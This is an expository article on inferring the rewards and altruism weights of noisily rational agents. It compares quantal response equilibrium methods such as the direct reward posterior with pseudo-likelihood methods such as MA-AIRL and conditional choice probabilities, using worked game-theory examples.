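# Inferring the rewards and altruism of noisily rational agents: pseudo-likelihood and quantal response methods compared

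## The problem: what an imperfect choice reveals about what an agent wants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward, a number that scores each outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, inferring an agent's reward, and so its goals, from its behaviour. Economists pursue the same aim under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently arrived at much the same mathematics.

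A reward is more useful than a record of behaviour because it still applies in new circumstances. An economist who knows what car buyers value can predict their response to an untried tax. An engineer who cannot write down what counts as a clean table can have a robot learn it from people who clean tables. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24%.

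Real behaviour is hard to interpret because agents make mistakes and also sometimes want to help or harm one another. When an agent gives up a gain and another benefits, the first agent may have meant to help or may simply have chosen badly. An observer who misjudges how error-prone that agent is will also misjudge its altruism.

### Policies and noisy choice

The standard setting for a single agent is a Markov decision process. The agent is in one of several states and picks an action; the state and the action together determine the reward and the chances of each possible next state. Nothing earlier matters, which is what the word "Markov" means. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A good action may pay off only later, so the value of action a in state s has to include the future:

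Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later.

If we assume that an agent always takes the action with the highest value, a single mistake rules out every reward under which it is a mistake, including the true one, because the assumption gives mistakes probability zero. Most methods therefore assume softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value). The rationality parameter β sets how sharply choices follow values. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it comes close to always picking the best action. With only two options, the log-odds of picking one over the other (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal β times the difference in their values. If one option is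 worth 4 more than the other, the agent picks it 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 1.

These numbers mean something only relative to the scale of the rewards. Double every reward and halve β, and all the probabilities stay the same. (Much of economics writes λ for this parameter; below, λ means only altruism.)

A low β does not necessarily mean that the agent was careless. In the economists' version of the model, as Rawat and Rust explain, people may choose perfectly well based on factors the observer cannot see, so their choices only look random. Machine learning researchers usually reach the same formula by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. Because both approaches give the same probabilities, an observer cannot tell from an estimate of β where the noise came from.

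### Working back to the reward

Bayesian methods treat the unknown reward as something to hold graded beliefs about. The prior is the probability that the observer gives to each candidate reward before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood of a candidate is the probability that an agent with that reward would have behaved as this one did; under softmax choice, the observer finds it by multiplying together the probabilities of the actions that the agent took. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that everything adds up to one, gives the posterior, the updated probability distribution over rewards:

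posterior(R) ∝ prior(R) × likelihood(observed choices, given R)

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem into this form. Earlier work, notably Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for rewards that would make it so. Usually far too many rewards fit. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and Ramachandran and Amir gave a four-state example in which a high reward at any one of three states would explain the same policy. They kept all the candidate rewards and weighted them, using a softmax likelihood that allowed for mistakes by the agent. They tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated agents that were deliberately flawed. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and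 another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

The choice of prior matters here. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior when the observer has no idea what to expect, one that peaks at zero when most states probably carry negligible reward, and one with weight at both extremes for planning problems, where a few goal states matter a great deal and the rest do not.

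Ramachandran and Amir's method takes a lot of computation, because the observer must find the best policy under each candidate reward to compute its likelihood, and the algorithm visits many candidates. They reduced the computation by moving in small steps between neighbouring rewards, keeping the old policy and updating it only when it was no longer optimal. They also fixed the rationality parameter in advance. That may be acceptable for an agent that cares only about itself, but when an agent might care about others, the chosen value can determine whether the observer concludes that it does.

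### The altruism weight

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, represent concern for others with one number per agent. Agent i has an intrinsic reward r_i, which is what it gains for itself, and an altruism weight λ_i. In a group of n agents it acts on the combined reward

R_i = r_i + λ_i/(n−1) × (sum of the other agents' r_k)

Dividing by n−1 turns the sum into an average, so λ_i is the weight that the agent puts on the welfare of the average other member of the group, relative to its own. At λ = 0 the agent is selfish. At λ = 1 it values a gain to the average other member as much as an equal gain to itself. At λ = −1 it values a *loss* to the average other member as much as an equal gain to itself, so it would give up anything less than one unit to make the average other member lose one.

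The idea goes back to the altruism scale that Sawyer published in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1966. The scale measures co-operative, individualistic and competitive orientations, which correspond roughly to λ = 1, 0 and −1. *Evaluation of help by a potential recipient* (Rosen, 1971) quotes Sawyer's definition of altruism as "the value one places on the welfare of another", relative to one's own.

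Splitting R_i into two parts is useful because r_i and λ_i are properties of the agent, while R_i changes with the other agents in its group. An observer who knows both parts can predict how the agent will behave with a partner it has never met. Knowing only the combined reward in one group is not enough to do this.

The formula also covers two familiar kinds of game. If every agent has λ = −1, the combined rewards always sum to zero and the game is pure conflict. If every agent has λ = n−1, they all have the same combined reward and the group is a team. That means λ = 1 for two agents but λ = 4 for five, because in a group of five an agent with λ = 1 gives its own welfare as much weight as that of the other four put together.

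Villin and Dimitrakakis make some strong simplifications. They assume that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, which is plausible for relatives or close colleagues but much less so for strangers. They also assume that an agent's λ is the same whoever it is with. This leaves out much of ordinary social life, such as people who are generous to friends but cold to rivals, or who repay kindness with kindness. A linear formula also cannot represent a dislike of inequality in itself.

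### Noise that looks like kindness

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. Option A gives the agent 10 and another person nothing. Option B gives the agent 6 and the other person 8. With only one other person the combined reward is the agent's own gain plus λ times the other's, so A is worth 10 and B is worth 6 + 8λ. The agent picks B 40% of the time. By the log-odds rule,

ln(0.4/0.6) = β(8λ − 4)

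The left side is about −0.41, which leaves one equation in two unknowns, with infinitely many solutions. If β = 1, then λ is about 0.45, and the agent is careful and considerate. It counts the other person's welfare at nearly half its own, which makes A and B almost equally attractive. If β = 0.1, then λ is about 0, and the agent is selfish and careless. It prefers A by a wide margin but often fails to pick it. Both agents would choose B 40% of the time. The two explanations therefore have equal likelihoods however many times the observer watches the same choice, and only the prior can favour one over the other.

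A different choice separates the effect of β from that of λ. If the agent chooses between 10 and 6 for itself, and neither option affects anyone else, it takes the 6 with probability 1/(1 + exp(4β)), which doesn't depend on λ.

| β | λ that fits picking B 40% of the time | How often the agent takes 6 over 10 for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 0.1 | about 0 | 40% |
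| 0.05 | −0.51 | 45% |

At the β in the bottom row, a purely selfish agent would pick B 45% of the time through error, so if the agent picks B only 40% of the time, the best explanation at that β is spite. The same apparently generous choices can fit kindness, indifference or hostility, depending on how much error the observer allows for.

In the added choice, taking the 6 is much stronger evidence of carelessness than taking the 10 is of carefulness. Suppose an observer initially thinks the careful, considerate agent (β = 1) and the careless, selfish one (β = 0.1) are equally likely. If the agent takes the 6 once, the odds become about 22 to 1 in favour of carelessness. Each time it takes the 10, the odds shift towards carefulness by a factor of only about 1.6, so it takes five such choices in a row to reach 12 to 1.

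This assumes that β is the same in both choices. If people take more care when only their own money is at stake, the added choice will overstate how careful they were when choosing between A and B, and the estimate of λ will be wrong. Without the added choice, an observer can still put a prior on β and average over it, as Villin and Dimitrakakis do. This is better than guessing a single value for β, since the posterior then covers the range of explanations in the table, but it doesn't help determine which explanation is right.

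Experimental economists ran into the same difficulty with public goods games, in which each player decides how much of a private stake to put into a pot that benefits the whole group. In the standard version, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing. Since nobody can contribute less than that, any mistake such a player makes looks like generosity. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, found that only about half of all cooperation came from people who understood the advantage of holding back but contributed anyway out of some form of kindness. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, took much the same approach as the example. They set one rate of return on a contribution for the contributor and another for everyone else, which separates the cost of giving from its benefit to others.

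### Several agents at once

In the example above, the other person has no move to make. Social psychologists have used choices of this kind to measure concern for others since the late 1960s, because a person's actions in a real interaction reflect beliefs about the other side as well as preferences. But most behaviour worth explaining comes from real interactions. These are usually modelled as Markov games, in which several agents act at once, each collects its own rewards, and their joint action determines the probability of each possible next state.

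Suppose the other person in the example receives the 8 only if they turn up to collect it, which they do with probability q. Option B is then worth 6 + 8qλ to the agent on average. If the agent has β = 1 and picks B 40% of the time, λ is 0.45 if the other person always turns up, but 0.9 if they turn up half the time. The estimate of the agent's altruism doubles even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

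The value of q can change, because the other person decides whether to turn up. That decision depends on how often the agent picks B, on the other person's own rewards and altruism, and on how noisily that person chooses. The observer knows none of these rewards and weights in advance. When the game runs over many steps, everyone's actions also affect which states come next, so the value of an action depends on what the others would do in every state it might lead to.

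For a single agent, a candidate reward and a value of β are enough to compute the probability of every choice. With several agents, the calculation becomes circular, because each agent's choice probabilities depend on the values of its options, which depend in turn on the other agents' choice probabilities. Quantal response methods handle this by solving for a quantal response equilibrium for every candidate set of rewards. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is its softmax response to the other agents' policies. Pseudo-likelihood methods instead estimate the other agents' policies from the data (in the example, how often the other person turned up) and use them to compute the probability of each agent's choices, without solving for an equilibrium.

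Three measures matter in comparing the methods. Sample efficiency is how accurate a method is for a given amount of observed behaviour. If the other person turns up half the time on average but the observer happens to see them turn up three times in five, plugging in 0.6 lowers the estimate of λ from 0.9 to 0.75, and only more data will correct the error. The computation a method needs is mostly the work for each candidate reward multiplied by the number of candidates, which is very large. Robustness is how accurate the estimates remain when the agents do not behave as the method assumes, for instance because they are still learning about one another and have not reached an equilibrium.

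## Quantal response methods: solving the game for every candidate reward

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which each player's policy is a noisy response to the others' policies. In the logit version, which all the methods below use, the noise follows the softmax rule:

π_i(a) ∝ exp(β × u_i(a, π_−i))

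Here u_i(a, π_−i) is player i's expected payoff from action a when the others follow the policies π_−i. A QRE satisfies this equation for every player and action at once. It is a fixed point, meaning that substituting the equilibrium policies into the right-hand side gives back the same policies. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that at least one QRE always exists. As β grows, QREs approach Nash equilibria, in which no player could gain by changing only their own policy.

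The choice of softmax matters because, without a specific form for the errors, a QRE can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*.

### A prisoner's dilemma

Two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player's utility is its own payoff plus λ times the other's.

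If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3λ and defecting 5. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting 1 + λ. When the other cooperates with probability q, the gain from cooperating is therefore

q(3λ − 2) + (1 − q)(4λ − 1) = 4λ − 1 − q(1 + λ)

Let both players have β = 1 and λ = 0.25. The gain is then −1.25q, and if both cooperate with the same probability p, the softmax rule gives

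p = 1/(1 + exp(1.25p))

The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so they cross only once, at about 0.38. A simple way to find the crossing is to put a guess for p into the right side and keep feeding the result back in. Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.349, 0.393, 0.380 and so on.

To infer λ, the observer repeats the calculation for other candidate values. Suppose the observer knows that β = 1 and sees 50 choices, 19 of them cooperative, by players who all have the same unknown λ. If p(λ) is the equilibrium rate of cooperation, the likelihood of λ is p(λ)^19 × (1 − p(λ))^31.

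| λ | Equilibrium cooperation | Likelihood, relative to λ = 0.25 | Posterior, if all three start equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 0.05 | 4.6% |
| 0.25 | 38% | 1 | 89.7% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.06 | 5.7% |

Every row needs its own equilibrium, because a change in λ changes the behaviour of both players. Near λ = 0.25, raising λ by 0.1 raises cooperation by about 6.6 percentage points. The increase would be 8.5 points if the other player's behaviour stayed fixed, but the other player also cooperates more, which makes defecting more tempting.

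### Games with many states

McKelvey and Palfrey extended the idea to games with several moves in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) by treating each decision point as if a separate agent controlled it. In a Markov game, the softmax rule applies in every state, and long-run values replace one-off payoffs.

Villin and Dimitrakakis define these values with a bonus for randomness. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a policy is. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if it picks at random. The value of a state to agent i is

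V_i(s) = expected sum over time of γ^t × (R_i + H(π_i)/β)

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof that this bonus leads to softmax choice: among all ways of spreading probability over actions, the softmax is the one that maximises expected value plus entropy. A QRE then has a definition much like that of a Nash equilibrium. No agent can raise its entropy-regularised value by changing its policy alone, and every policy has the form

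π_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q_i(s, a))

where Q_i averages over the other agents' actions, now and in every state that the game might reach.

As a side effect, this definition makes the modelled agent value its own future randomness, so it prefers states with more available actions, even if none of those actions gives a higher reward.

### The direct reward posterior

Villin and Dimitrakakis's direct reward posterior (DRP) applies Bayes' rule to every agent's intrinsic rewards and altruism weight together. The data can come from several groups with overlapping members, and an agent keeps the same r_i and λ_i in all of them. To score one candidate, the observer takes these steps:

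1. Give the candidate a prior probability. Villin and Dimitrakakis use a uniform prior on each λ between −5 and 5. For the intrinsic rewards they use a Gaussian prior that favours rewards that are the same everywhere, and so give no reason to prefer any action.
2. For each group, combine the intrinsic rewards and altruism weights into the rewards R_i that the agents act on.
3. Solve for the group's QRE under those rewards.
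4. Multiply together the probabilities that the equilibrium policies give to the actions the agents took, averaging over β, which is also unknown.
5. Multiply the result by the prior.

In symbols,

posterior(R) ∝ prior(R) × ∏ ∫ π*_R(a | s; β) dP(β)

where the product runs over every decision in every group, π*_R is the equilibrium under candidate R, and P(β) is the prior on β. All agents share one β, which Villin and Dimitrakakis assume for simplicity.

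There are far too many candidates to score them all. Villin and Dimitrakakis's main test has four agents, 512 states and five actions, which makes 10,240 intrinsic rewards and four altruism weights to infer. They therefore draw a sample of candidates from the posterior, using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. This method takes a random walk through the candidates. Each step moves towards higher posterior probability and then adds noise:

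new candidate = old candidate + (ε/2) × (gradient of the log posterior) + noise of variance ε

The gradient is the direction in which the log posterior rises fastest, and ε sets the size of the step. The noise keeps the walk from climbing to a peak and staying there. If the noise has this variance and the steps are small enough, the walk spends time in each region roughly in proportion to the region's posterior probability. The observer discards an initial warm-up period and keeps the rest as the sample.

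In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the prior is flat, the walk is at λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. The log-likelihood has a slope of about −21 there, so the next step lowers λ by about 0.10 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The walk drifts back towards 0.25 and then fluctuates around it.

"Stochastic" means each step uses a quick-to-compute random estimate of the gradient. Usually the estimate comes from a random part of the data; in DRP it also comes from a random value of β. Villin and Dimitrakakis chose this sampler because older ones, which propose a jump and then accept or reject it, were too slow with so many unknowns.

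Even so, every step of the walk requires computing a new equilibrium for every group, and the gradient has to account for how the whole equilibrium shifts as the rewards change. Villin and Dimitrakakis left DRP out of their largest experiment because it needed too much computation.

### How the method averages over β

DRP's formula and its algorithm treat β differently. The formula averages over β separately for each decision, as if the agents' carefulness changed at random every time they acted. The algorithm draws one β from the prior for each group at each step of the walk, solves for the equilibrium at that β, and uses that equilibrium for all the group's decisions.

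The formula and the algorithm therefore target different posteriors. For each decision, the formula averages the probability over all values of β. The algorithm's steps, taken together, follow the average of the *log*-likelihood, which penalises a candidate reward heavily if it fits badly at even some values of β.

Neither version learns β from the data, which can greatly affect the inferred altruism. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between option A, which gives it 10 and another person nothing, and option B, which gives it 6 and the other person 8. Suppose the agent is selfish and careless (λ = 0, β = 0.1) and picks B 40% of the time. The observer starts out thinking that β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, and also watches the agent choose many times between 10 and 6 for itself alone.

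If one unknown β governs all of these choices, the observer soon learns from the second kind of choice that the agent is careless, and the estimate of λ settles near 0. Under DRP's formula, the second kind of choice has the same averaged probability for every λ, so it cancels out of the posterior and the estimate settles at about 0.41. The algorithm ends up at about 0.44 because it keeps drawing β from the prior, and the draws never shift towards the value that fits. With either the formula or the algorithm, the observer concludes that a selfish agent is considerate, and more data does not correct the error.

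The remedy is to average over β once for the whole likelihood, or to treat β as another unknown that the walk updates. The problem is smaller when the prior is close to the true β. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's random games, the true β is 0.1, which is also the mean of their exponential prior if its parameter of 10 is a rate.

### Earlier methods with the same design

Economists have estimated models by solving them for each candidate set of parameters since at least 1987, when Rust published the nested fixed-point algorithm for a single decision-maker. An outer loop proposes a reward, and an inner loop solves the agent's decision problem under that reward to compute the likelihood. The outer loop then searches for a reward with a higher likelihood. DRP has the same structure, but its inner loop solves a game and its outer loop samples from a posterior instead of searching for the single best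 fit.

The inner loop is much more reliable with one agent. It starts from a guess at the values and repeatedly updates that guess. Kang proves that each update multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce any initial error to less than 1% of its size. The same argument shows that there is only one solution, because an update leaves solutions unchanged and so could not bring two of them closer together. With several agents the argument fails, because the other agents' policies change too.

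*Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a nested method for games in which each player moves through its own states independently and the others affect only its rewards. The algorithm solves for the equilibrium, works out how it would shift if the rewards changed, adjusts the rewards and repeats. It produces one best-fitting set of rewards and no posterior. In a simulated chase with two predators and one prey, the inferred rewards reproduced the observed policies at least 100 times more closely, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are), than rewards inferred by a version that ignored the players' effects on one another.

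*Bayesian Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Policy Recommendation* (Martin and Sandholm, 2021) had already combined a posterior over rewards with equilibrium solving, but only for two players with exactly opposed interests. An observer watches a game without seeing the rewards, then recommends a policy for one player. For each candidate game, the method works backwards from the last time step, solving for a Nash equilibrium or a QRE in every state, and uses the resulting policies to compute the likelihood of the observed play. A sampler then draws games from the posterior, and the observer recommends the policy that does best on average across them against an opponent who exploits its weaknesses.

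They give an example of why the whole posterior is useful. A player has two actions. With 60% probability, the first pays 1 and the second pays 0. With 40% probability, the first pays 0 and the second pays 2. The first action is better in the more probable game, but the second has the higher average payoff, 0.8 compared with 0.6. In their simulations, recommendations based on the whole posterior beat both those based on the single most probable game and those that imitated the observed player.

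Martin and Sandholm's setting excludes altruism, and they fix the rationality parameter in advance. They consider only games in which the players' interests are opposed, so every state has a unique QRE. They warn that an observer who extends the method to other games may have to choose among several equilibria.

### Is the equilibrium unique?

DRP needs exactly one equilibrium for each candidate reward and value of β. Otherwise the probability of the data under that reward is not uniquely defined. QREs are not unique in general, although Villin and Dimitrakakis write that, unlike Nash equilibria, they "are unique for a given reward function".

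Suppose two players each pick A or B, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the other player picks A with probability p, then A is worth p and B is worth 1 − p. An equilibrium in which both pick A with probability p must satisfy

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(2p − 1)))

One solution is always p = 1/2, where the right-hand side has a slope of β/2. This is the only solution when β is at most 2. Above 2, the curve is steep enough to cross the diagonal three times. At β = 3, there are three QREs, in which the players pick A 7%, 50% or 93% of the time.

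Multiple equilibria can also arise in the games that Villin and Dimitrakakis study. Suppose matching on the first move leads to a state that gives both players a reward of 1 per step forever, while failing to match leads to a state that gives no reward. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, as in their random games. Matching is then worth 9(1 + λ) to a player with altruism weight λ, because the partner's reward counts too. There are three equilibria if β times this amount exceeds 2, which happens when both players have λ above about 1.2. This threshold is well inside their prior's range of −5 to 5.

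The published version of Villin and Dimitrakakis's paper cites *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) to support the claim that the QRE is unique. Leonardos and colleagues prove that a QRE exists in any one-shot game with positive noise, but they prove uniqueness only for competitive games in which each player plays a two-player game against each of its neighbours in a network and everyone's payoffs, suitably weighted, add up to zero. Villin and Dimitrakakis's games do not in general meet this condition, and they have many states, which the theorem does not cover.

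Other papers are also imprecise about whether the QRE is unique. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the QRE for risk-averse players as "unique by construction" in one place and as "commonly unique under sufficient regularity" in another.

Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique under a broader condition for their class of games. Their matrix C contains the coefficients that describe how the players' behaviour affects one another's rewards. The condition is that C + Cᵀ has no positive eigenvalue, which roughly means that the players' interests do not reinforce each other. Two-player zero-sum games meet this condition because one player's coefficients cancel the other's, but the matching game does not.

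Enough noise also guarantees a single equilibrium. With two options, raising the value of one by a small amount raises the probability of choosing it by at most β/4 times that amount. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from cooperating changes by 1 + λ as q goes from 0 to 1. If λ is above −1 and β(1 + λ) is below 4, a change in one player's probability of cooperating always causes a smaller change in the other's, so only one pair of policies can be consistent. The earlier example, with β = 1 and λ = 0.25, meets this condition because β(1 + λ) is 1.25.

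Altruism can give the same game more than one equilibrium. When λ is between 1/4 and 2/3, each player prefers to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates. At λ = 3/7 and β = 5, there are three equilibria. In one, both players cooperate half the time. In the other two, one player cooperates about 97% of the time and the other about 3%. An observer who saw one of these unequal equilibria might think one player was very altruistic and the other selfish, although both have the same altruism weight.

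### What several equilibria do to the likelihood

If a reward has several equilibria, its likelihood depends on which one the solver finds. Suppose the players in the matching game have β = 3 and pick A in all 20 observed choices. The probability of these choices is 23% under the equilibrium in which they pick A 93% of the time, but about one in a million under the equilibrium in which they pick A 50% of the time.

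A rival explanation is that the players don't care about matching but each gets 0.86 for picking A. It also predicts A 93% of the time, so the two explanations should fit the choices equally well. But if the solver returns the 50% equilibrium for the matching game, the observer will favour the rival by about 240,000 to 1.

The Langevin walk can fail as well. Villin and Dimitrakakis justify it by arguing that small changes in rewards produce smooth changes in policies, but that need not hold when there are several equilibria. Suppose that β = 3, the players in the matching game mostly pick A, and a penalty on A slowly increases. At a penalty of about 0.14, the mostly-A equilibrium disappears, and the solution jumps from 79% A to 4% A. The likelihood jumps too, so the gradient on either side of the jump is a misleading guide to the likelihood on the other.

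The solver may also fail to find an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with λ = 3/7 and β = 5, suppose it starts both players at 90% cooperation and repeatedly replaces both policies with their soft responses. Both players' cooperation drops to 5%, rises to 96%, and ends up alternating forever between about 97% and 3%. Updating the policies more gradually can prevent this, but doesn't determine which equilibrium the players were in.

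One fix is to pick an equilibrium by a fixed rule. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games, following the logit QRE continuously from random play at β = 0 leads to a single Nash equilibrium as β rises and the noise vanishes. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out where this path leads in two-player coordination games with two actions each. A solver that follows the path gives every reward a definite likelihood, but the likelihood is right only if the players are on the path too. The matching game above is an exception to McKelvey and Palfrey's result. Its path stays at 50% however large β becomes, so the solver could never account for two people who have learned to meet at A.

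Another fix is to find all the equilibria, give each a prior probability and average over them. This adds more computation to an already demanding calculation, and in a large Markov game it is hard to know whether the list of equilibria is complete. But if the players keep to one equilibrium throughout, an observer can identify it from their behaviour and estimate their policies directly from the same data.

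## Pseudo-likelihood methods: scoring each agent against the observed play of the others

Pseudo-likelihood methods use the agents' observed behaviour in place of the equilibrium. With the others' behaviour fixed, each agent faces an ordinary decision problem, and its reward can be estimated by softmax regression, a standard method for explaining choices among a few options.

The name "pseudo-likelihood" comes from spatial statistics. Suppose a botanist maps which plants in a 10-by-10 plot are diseased, and neighbouring plants infect one another. A typical model gives every possible map a weight, and the probability of the observed map is its weight divided by the total for all 2^100 maps, which are far too many to add up. To avoid this sum, Besag (1975) replaced the joint probability with a product of conditional probabilities, as *Calibration of conditional composite likelihood for Bayesian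 inference on Gibbs random fields* (2015) recounts. Here, each factor is the probability of one plant's state given the observed states of all the others. A plant is either diseased or healthy, so each factor requires a sum over only two possibilities, and 100 of these sums replace the sum over 2^100 maps. The product differs from the probability of the map because it counts each link between neighbours twice, once from each side.

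In a game, the agents take the place of the plants. Some methods follow Besag and condition on the observed actions of the other agents, while others use estimates of those agents' policies.

### Conditioning on the others' actions

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called MA-AIRL, which stays close to Besag's. It assumes that the agents are in a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE). Imagine the agents taking turns. Each looks at the others' current actions, a_−i, and redraws its own action by the softmax rule:

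π_i(a_i | a_−i) ∝ exp(β × R_i(a_i, a_−i))

The turns go on indefinitely, and the LSBRE is the long-run frequency of each combination of actions. In a Markov game, Yu and colleagues apply the same procedure in every state, working backwards from the last time step and using long-run values instead of one-off payoffs.

In a QRE, an agent responds to the others' policies, so it averages over everything they might do, and the agents' errors are independent. In an LSBRE, an agent responds to the others' particular actions, which makes the agents' actions correlated. In the LSBRE of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with β = 1 and λ = 0.25 for both players, a player cooperates 22% of the time in reply to cooperation and 50% of the time in reply to defection. Overall, each player cooperates 39% of the time, close to the 38% of the QRE, but both cooperate only 9% of the time, compared with 15% in the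 QRE.

For a given order of turns, the process settles into a single long-run distribution, so each reward has only one LSBRE. The matching game with β = 3 has three QREs but only one LSBRE, in which the players match 95% of the time, equally often on A and on B.

The long-run frequencies usually have no simple formula, but the conditional probabilities do. MA-AIRL therefore looks for the rewards that maximise

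∑ log π_i(a_i | a_−i, s)

where the sum runs over every agent and every observed time step. Suppose the players in the matching game both pick A in ten rounds running. Each of the 20 choices has a conditional probability of 95%, so the pseudo-likelihood is about 38%, and the observer never has to ask which equilibrium the players are in. The actual probability of those ten rounds under the LSBRE is only about 0.06%, because the players should have matched on B about half the time. A pseudo-likelihood can be very far from the probability of the data.

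The turn-taking model can be inexact when agents differ in altruism. In the prisoner's dilemma, when the other player switches from defecting to cooperating, player i's log-odds of cooperating change by −β(1 + λ_i). In any joint distribution of two yes-or-no actions, this change must be the same for both players, so their conditional probabilities can come from a single joint distribution only if they have the same altruism weight. If their weights differ, the long-run frequencies depend on the order of the turns and don't exactly match the conditional probabilities in the objective. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the mismatch is small when the conditional probabilities come from a large dataset.

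It also matters whether the agents can see one another's moves, because agents who choose simultaneously cannot react to each other's actual actions. Suppose two players with λ = 0.25 and β = 1 are in a QRE, and an observer who knows β fits the conditional probabilities above. The estimate of λ settles at about 0.22 rather than 0.25, however many rounds the observer watches.

Over many time steps, even the conditional probabilities are hard to compute, because their values depend on everything that might happen later. MA-AIRL handles this with adversarial training. For each agent it trains a classifier to tell observed behaviour from behaviour that a simulated policy generates:

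D_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_i) + q_i(a_i | s))

Here q_i is the simulated policy and f_i contains the reward estimate. Training alternates between updating the classifiers to distinguish simulated behaviour from that of the real agents and updating the policies to make the two harder to distinguish. When training succeeds, q_i approximates the agent's policy and f_i measures how much better each action is than the agent's average.

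This scales to large games, but the simulated policies still have to learn to play alongside one another. MA-AIRL therefore has to do some of the work of finding an equilibrium, even though its objective doesn't include one. The simulated policies depend only on the state, although the derivation conditions on the other agents' actions. MA-AIRL sets β to 1 and returns one set of combined rewards, without a posterior or separate altruism weights.

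### Plugging in the others' policies

The alternative is to estimate how often the others take each action and treat those frequencies as their policies. Suppose an observer of the prisoner's dilemma sees player 1 cooperate 45% of the time and player 2 cooperate 30% of the time, and knows that β = 1. When the other player cooperates with probability q, the gain from cooperating is 4λ − 1 − q(1 + λ). Putting player 2's frequency into player 1's choice gives

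ln(0.45/0.55) = 4λ − 1 − 0.30(1 + λ)

so player 1's altruism weight is about 0.30. Putting player 1's frequency into player 2's choice gives

ln(0.30/0.70) = 4λ − 1 − 0.45(1 + λ)

so player 2's is about 0.17. Each answer takes one line of algebra, and the observer never solves for an equilibrium.

Games with many states need one more step, because an agent also cares about what happens later. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, worked out how to value the future from observed choices. "Conditional choice probabilities" is the economists' term for a policy. Kang derives the identity behind the method. Under softmax choice, the quantity

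Q(s, a) − ln π(a | s)/β

is the same for every action and equals the value of the state. The observer can therefore replace the unknown optimal values with the values of the policy the agent was seen to follow.

Suppose an agent decides each period whether to continue a joint project or quit for good. Quitting is worth nothing, γ = 0.9, β = 1, and the agent continues 80% of the time. Counting later decisions at a discount, such an agent makes 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.57 decisions on average. If r is the unknown reward for continuing, each decision brings 0.8r in expected reward and 0.50 in entropy, so being in the project is worth 3.57 × (0.8r + 0.50). Continuing then beats quitting by

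r + 0.9 × 3.57 × (0.8r + 0.50) = 3.57r + 1.61

Under the softmax rule, this difference equals ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so r is about −0.06. If each period of the project reduces the agent's own reward by 0.5 and increases a partner's by 1, then r = −0.5 + λ, and λ is about 0.44.

The numbers 3.57 and 1.61 come from the observed policy and do not depend on r, so the observer calculates them once and can then score any candidate reward with one multiplication and one addition. With many states, 3.57 becomes a matrix of the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state. Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, turned this into a short machine learning procedure that counts the choices in each state, inverts one matrix to value the observed policy, and then adjusts the reward until it fits the choices.

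The method needs enough observations to estimate the policy in every state that matters. When a state is rare, the observer can use frequencies from similar states, as Hotz and Miller allowed in their study of parents' contraceptive choices.

When the rewards are already known, as when an experimenter pays people in money, altruism becomes a coefficient in a logistic regression. The log-odds of one action over another are the sum of three terms:

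- β × (difference in the agent's own discounted rewards)
- βλ × (difference in the others' average discounted rewards)
- the difference in discounted future entropy, with a coefficient of 1.

The regression estimates β and βλ, and dividing the second by the first gives λ. As the first section explained, this works only if the data include choices with different trade-offs between the agent's gain and the others'. When the rewards are unknown too, λ multiplies other unknowns, so the regression is no longer linear.

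### From one agent to several

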